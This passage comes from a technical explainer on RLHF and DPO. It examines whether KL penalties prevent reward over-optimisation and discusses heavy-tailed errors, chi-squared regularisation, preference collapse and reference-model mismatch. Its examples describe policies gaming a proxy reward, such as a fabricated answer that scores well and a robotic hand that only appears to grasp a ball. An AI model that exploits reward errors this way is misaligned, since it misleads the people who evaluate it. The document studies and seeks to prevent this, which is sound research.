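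However, accuracy fell in four of the five groups, including questions that the initial model solved 60% to 80% of the time. A general loss of quality from unstable updates would look much the same. The gradient penalty could plausibly reduce that loss too, so its benefit on MATH may not come from a more accurate reward. These policies had at most 3 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the penalty works as well on much larger models.

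## Does staying near the reference prevent over-optimisation?

The case for a KL penalty as a remedy for over-optimisation has four premises:

- The proxy reward is accurate for policies near the reference model.
- KL divergence measures the kind of nearness that keeps the proxy accurate.
- A penalty achieves more than stopping training early.
- The harm that the penalty prevents exceeds the improvement that it blocks.

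If some of these claims are false, the penalty may still stabilise the updates, but it would not remedy over-optimisation.

### Is the proxy accurate near the reference?

Developers usually train a reward model on responses from the reference model or one like it, so its average error on those responses is small. If the policy keeps producing similar responses, the average error should stay small.

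However, the average error can be small even when the error on a rare response is large. In the example about Paris, the fabricated answer's proxy reward is too high by 6, but the reference model gives that answer only 1% of the time, so the average error is 0.06. A reward model with this flaw would do well on any test made up of the reference model's typical answers. The premise therefore justifies small moves away from the reference, but not moves that make rare responses common.

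Other errors exist even at the reference. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can differ from what people want, for instance when labellers choose a response that only appears to complete the task. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model that reproduces such labels perfectly is as wrong near the reference as far from it. Gold-reward experiments can't detect these errors, because they treat the gold model as the truth. In the legal-reasoning run described earlier, correct answers fell by a third while the KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats.

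### How a heavy-tailed error defeats the penalty

The inequality from the discussion of regret gives some support for using KL divergence to measure nearness. It bounds the average size of the reward error, E_π[h], using the KL divergence and the term log E_ref[exp(c h)], where c is any positive number. A small KL divergence therefore limits the average error if the second term is finite. That term is infinite for every c when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

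In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the KL penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed. For any such reward, any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε.

Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². Under the reference model, it then exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹². A policy that gives such responses a probability of 0.001, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a KL divergence of

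0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log 0.999 ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

The move adds at least 1,000 to the expected proxy reward. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.002, and even at β = 1,000 it is only 20. Yet 99.9% of the policy's answers are the same as before, so its true reward need not improve.

More extreme errors can produce the same gain with less divergence from the reference. Under the same distribution, the error exceeds a billion with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Giving those responses a probability of one in a million also adds at least 1,000 to the proxy, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. The proof repeats this step with ever larger errors, so that the gain stays the same while the divergence goes to zero. It applies to language models because a policy with suitable next-token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over complete responses.

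If the tail is exponential instead, so that the error exceeds x with probability exp(−x), the one-in-a-trillion responses have errors of about 28. Giving them a probability of 0.001 still increases the KL divergence by 0.02 nats, but it adds only 0.03 to the proxy. Adding 1,000 to the proxy requires a divergence of at least about 993 nats. A penalty with β below 1 would still not prevent that move, because the gain of 1,000 would exceed the penalty of 993β. The penalty strength therefore has to suit the scale of the errors as well as the shape of their tail.

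Normally distributed errors have thinner tails and are easier to control. If the error and the true reward are independent and both standard normal, the best policy at β = 1 raises the mean of each by 1, with a KL divergence of 1 nat from the reference. Halving β doubles both gains. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, when the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, the mean true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

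### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens were roughly normally distributed, and so were the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

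Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed to find adversarial inputs. The best string scored 2.24, while the chat model's answers averaged 0.33. The chat model gave that string a log-probability of about −1,340, so using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

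These results suggest that ordinary reward models have light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Training would be unlikely to find a response that appears once in a trillion samples, unless less extreme responses led the policy towards it. Developers can rule out the problem by limiting the reward to a fixed range. Self-play win rates already lie between 0 and 1, so moving 0.1% of the probability can raise them by at most 0.001. But limiting a reward can introduce another error. If a trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, it gives the agent no incentive to seek larger profits or avoid larger losses.

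If errors are light-tailed, the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on true reward, whereas their positive result assumes the two are independent. In one of their examples, true rewards are normally distributed, and the proxy has errors only for answers whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. But the highest proxy scores come mostly from answers in this middle range with large positive errors, so stronger optimisation stops selecting the answers with the highest true rewards.

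### When KL understates the risk

Even a modest error can grow faster than the KL divergence as the policy moves. If e is the root-mean-square error of the reward under the reference model, then

E_π[h] ≤ e √C, where C = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

C is the average ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, and the KL divergence is the average of that ratio's logarithm. In the Paris example at β = 1, the fabricated answer is 47 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. This ratio is averaged as 47 in C but as 3.85 in the KL divergence. With e = 0.6 and C = 22.6, the inequality allows an average error of 2.85, and the actual error is 2.83.

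*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this inequality to argue that KL is too weak for offline training. It adds a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which differs from C only by its scale and a constant. If rewards span a range R, a KL penalty alone lets the best policy raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. For R = 5 and β = 0.5, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

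In the Paris example at β = 0.5, a model with only the KL penalty gives the fabricated answer 98% of the time, and its expected gold reward is −0.97. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces that answer's share to 8% and raises the expected gold reward to 0.51, which is higher than the KL penalty alone achieves at any β. Even with both penalties, the fabricated answer's share rises to 38% at β = 0.1.

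The same change carries over to DPO. Where DPO has the logarithm of the ratio z = π/π_ref, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) has

φ(z) = z + log z

and its loss for a pair is

−log σ( β φ(z_w) − β φ(z_l) )

with the difference in brackets limited to a fixed range. The logarithm remains because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, where the derivation of the loss breaks down. Suppose judges prefer the winner 73% of the time and β = 0.1. If the loser's probability stays the same, the DPO loss is lowest when the winner has become 22,000 times as likely, and the χPO loss when it has become about 9 times as likely.

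### A case where no KL penalty works well

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and n comparisons. The reference model gives a safe response (reward ½) half the time, two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each, and a poor response (reward 0) otherwise. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but which is which can be learned only from data containing them. For n = 100, about 13% of datasets contain neither, and the reward model may then score the wrong one higher.

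When that happens, with a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the model gives the bad rare response 60% of the time and the safe one 40%. Increasing β can raise the safe response's share, but only to about 83%, because a strong penalty also keeps the poor response common. With the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1, the model gives the safe response 93% of the time and the bad one 3%.

The example also reproduces likelihood displacement. Under the KL penalty at β = 0.1, every response in the data becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The supervised loss that Liu and colleagues derived from a worst-case reward does not solve the problem in general. Huang and colleagues prove that its guarantee fails without convexity, which neural networks generally lack.

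χPO can provably compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if other policies are poorly covered. Ordinary DPO has no such guarantee. The proof assumes that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range for all responses, including those that appear in no comparison. The loss limits these rewards only for the pairs in the data, so in practice protection for unlabelled responses depends on how the network generalises.

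In their experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

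With the usual settings, β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods did equally well. Bad settings harmed χPO far less, although it also declined after four passes at β = 0.05. For the same β, χPO stayed much closer to the reference model, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty.

### Does the argument hold in online training?

The inequality concerns where the reward model's training data came from. If developers train a reward model once, on the reference model's responses, and then run reinforcement learning against it, the argument applies as it does offline. If they collect new labels in every round, the reward model is also trained on responses that the policy now writes, so the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the original reference's overstates the uncertainty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that online feedback can reduce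 over-optimisation and leave settings beyond offline alignment to future work. In the self-play experiments with RSPO, a chi-squared penalty helped less than a reverse KL penalty.

The inequality is also too pessimistic at the distances from the reference model that policies reach in practice. C is at least the exponential of the KL divergence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on hedging against regret, PPO reached its highest gold reward at a KL divergence of 27 nats, where C is at least 500 billion. The inequality would then allow an average error 700,000 times the error under the reference model. Reward models evidently generalise much better than this worst case, for reasons that neither divergence captures. Kwa and colleagues similarly conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

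### Is a penalty better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, with several penalty strengths. When they plotted gold reward against KL divergence, all the runs followed the same curve. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, at a smaller divergence, much as if they had stopped an unpenalised run at that point.

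The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. Their runs without a penalty were also somewhat restrained, because PPO limits each update, which slows the policy's movement away from the initial model. They don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

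The best argument for a penalty is that it determines where training settles on the curve of true reward against distance from the reference, even if it can't change the curve itself. Early stopping requires someone to notice that the true reward has peaked, whereas a penalised run can continue without drifting much further. Developers can also reuse a penalty setting that worked on a similar task.

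That makes the choice of β important. The earlier curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4 peaks at 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.8. If the proxy reward rises by 1 for each unit of distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, then the penalised objective is d − βd² and training settles at d = 1/(2β). The table shows the effect of β in this example.

| β | KL where training settles (nats) | Gold reward |
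|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.11 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 0.056 | 80 | 1.1 |
| 0.028 | 320 | −2.8 |

Doubling the ideal β loses about 15% of the gain, while dividing it by four leaves the model worse than it was before training. A penalty that is too strong is therefore safer than one that is too weak when no gold measurement is available. But finding the ideal β requires the same gold measurement as deciding when to stop training.

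There is also evidence that the curve relating quality to distance from the initial model can change. TR-DPO and DPO policies at the same distance differed in quality, and reference resets reached gold rewards that no fixed penalty matched. In the AlpacaFarm experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, which used early stopping, a KL penalty still raised the win rate by four to nine points over no penalty. When old samples make training unstable, a run may collapse before the point at which a developer would want to stop it. The equivalence that Gao and colleagues found is best read as a result about their set-up rather than a general law.

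### Preference collapse

A penalty towards the reference also preserves the reference model's biases. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that this happens even with a perfect reward model. They start from the idea that if 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, a model that recommends one or the other should recommend coffee 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a policy matches preferences in this way if its probabilities are proportional to exp(r). The KL-regularised optimum is instead proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), and the two are the same only if β = 1 and the reference model gives all responses equal probability.

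Suppose most people prefer coffee, but the reference model recommends tea 99% of the time. With a penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy recommends coffee only 1.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores one side's preferences, preference collapse. A weaker penalty reduces the reference model's influence but exaggerates the majority's preference. If the reference model recommended each drink half the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would recommend coffee 98% of the time. A β that gives the right proportions for one question will be wrong for others.

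Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence, such as chi-squared, doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't change the training target. Xiao and colleagues instead replace the penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the optimal policy's probabilities proportional to exp(r). An entropy bonus alone would also spread probability over nonsense, so they keep the KL penalty for text to which the reference model assigns low probability.

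With β = 1, this reduced the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But at β = 0.1, the Llama model's answers grew from 131 to as many as 256 tokens, perhaps because each extra token can add to the entropy.

The measurements probably overstate the problem, because they compare the probabilities of two particular texts rather than of two opinions. A long answer is usually far less likely than a short one, so the reference model's preference within a pair was often close to 0% or 100% whatever the answers recommended. A model could recommend coffee in many wordings, each improbable, and still recommend it 60% of the time. Matching labellers' preferences is also the wrong aim for questions with a correct answer. If 30% of labellers choose the wrong answer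 to a sum, the model shouldn't give it 30% of the time.

### When the reference prefers the worse answer

In DPO, the reference model can weaken the updates on the pairs that the policy most needs to learn from. As before, let s and s_ref be the winner's lead in log-probability under the policy and under the reference model. A pair's weight in the gradient is then σ(−β(s − s_ref)).

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, give an example with β = 1, s_ref = −3 and s = −1. The policy still gives the worse answer 2.7 times the probability of the better one, but the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12 because the policy's margin is already well above the reference's. They call this premature satisfaction. At β = 0.1, the same drop in weight requires margins ten times as large, which are possible because a response's log-probability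 is summed over many tokens.

The updates weaken because the regularised objective requires it. If judges prefer the better answer 73% of the time and β = 1, the optimal s is only 1 higher than s_ref. With s_ref = −3, the optimal s is −2, so even the optimal policy assigns the worse answer a higher probability. This is a direct result of staying near a reference model that favours the worse answer.

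Reference models often give a higher probability to the worse answer in a preference pair than to the better one. Yuan and colleagues compared three reference models on about 61,000 training pairs. Even the best of them, which they had already trained on preferences, gave a higher probability to the worse answer in about 45% of pairs.

Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, replaces s_ref with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. (They shorten the name to HyPO, but an unrelated earlier method of that name adds an explicit KL term.) In the example, the pair's weight rises to 0.73. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and otherwise identical settings, the Hybrid-DPO policy assigned the preferred answer the higher probability in 60.4% of test pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO. It also won 55.9% of direct comparisons.

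The full method raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 34.7%, but it also used a better reference model and required a larger margin between winner and loser. The change to s_ref alone provided about half of the gain over DPO, averaged over two Llama models.

AIPO, described earlier, instead gives these pairs less weight. Both methods improved on DPO, which makes sense if their labels differed in quality. If a label is reliable and the reference model ranks the pair the other way, the reference model is probably wrong, and the policy should move away from it. But when a reward model ranks two very similar answers, the label may be wrong, and the reference model's opposite ranking is a useful warning. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify label noise. They tested it only offline, and online training with an AI judge may have more pairs with doubtful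 labels.

### Recipes without a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits how far the policy can follow a faulty proxy but does not repair the proxy. They cite two 2025 recipes that successfully train reasoning models without it. Open-Reasoner-Zero used ordinary PPO with rule-based rewards. DAPO removed the KL term from GRPO-style training on long chains of reasoning, arguing that a large divergence from the initial model is acceptable if it supports better reasoning.

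As described earlier, the developers of GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax also trained without the penalty, while *Scaling Up RL* kept it but reset the reference. These examples show that good results in reasoning don't require a fixed reference, but most of them don't isolate the effect of removing it.

Checkable rewards weaken the case for a penalty because they don't become less reliable as the model moves away from the reference. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution is as accurate for an unusual derivation as for a familiar one. A reward that is either 0 or 1 also can't have a heavy-tailed error.

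The penalty can still limit learning, especially on hard problems. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, the optimal policy solves a problem 99.6% of the time if the reference model solves it 1% of the time, but only 2% of the time if the reference model solves it once in a million attempts. At β = 0.05, it solves both more than 99% of the time. When a penalty this weak lowers accuracy, as it did for the smaller model on GSM8K with rule-based rewards, it probably does so by slowing or disturbing training, because it hardly changes the optimal policy.

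A penalty can still help when the checker is correct. Lanchantin and colleagues saw runs collapse despite accurate rewards, and Shah and colleagues found that a very small KL penalty prevented instability in their asynchronous runs. A checker that examines only the final answer also doesn't reward clear explanations or abilities unrelated to the task. Developers who care about those need to either reward them or keep the model fairly close to one that already has them.
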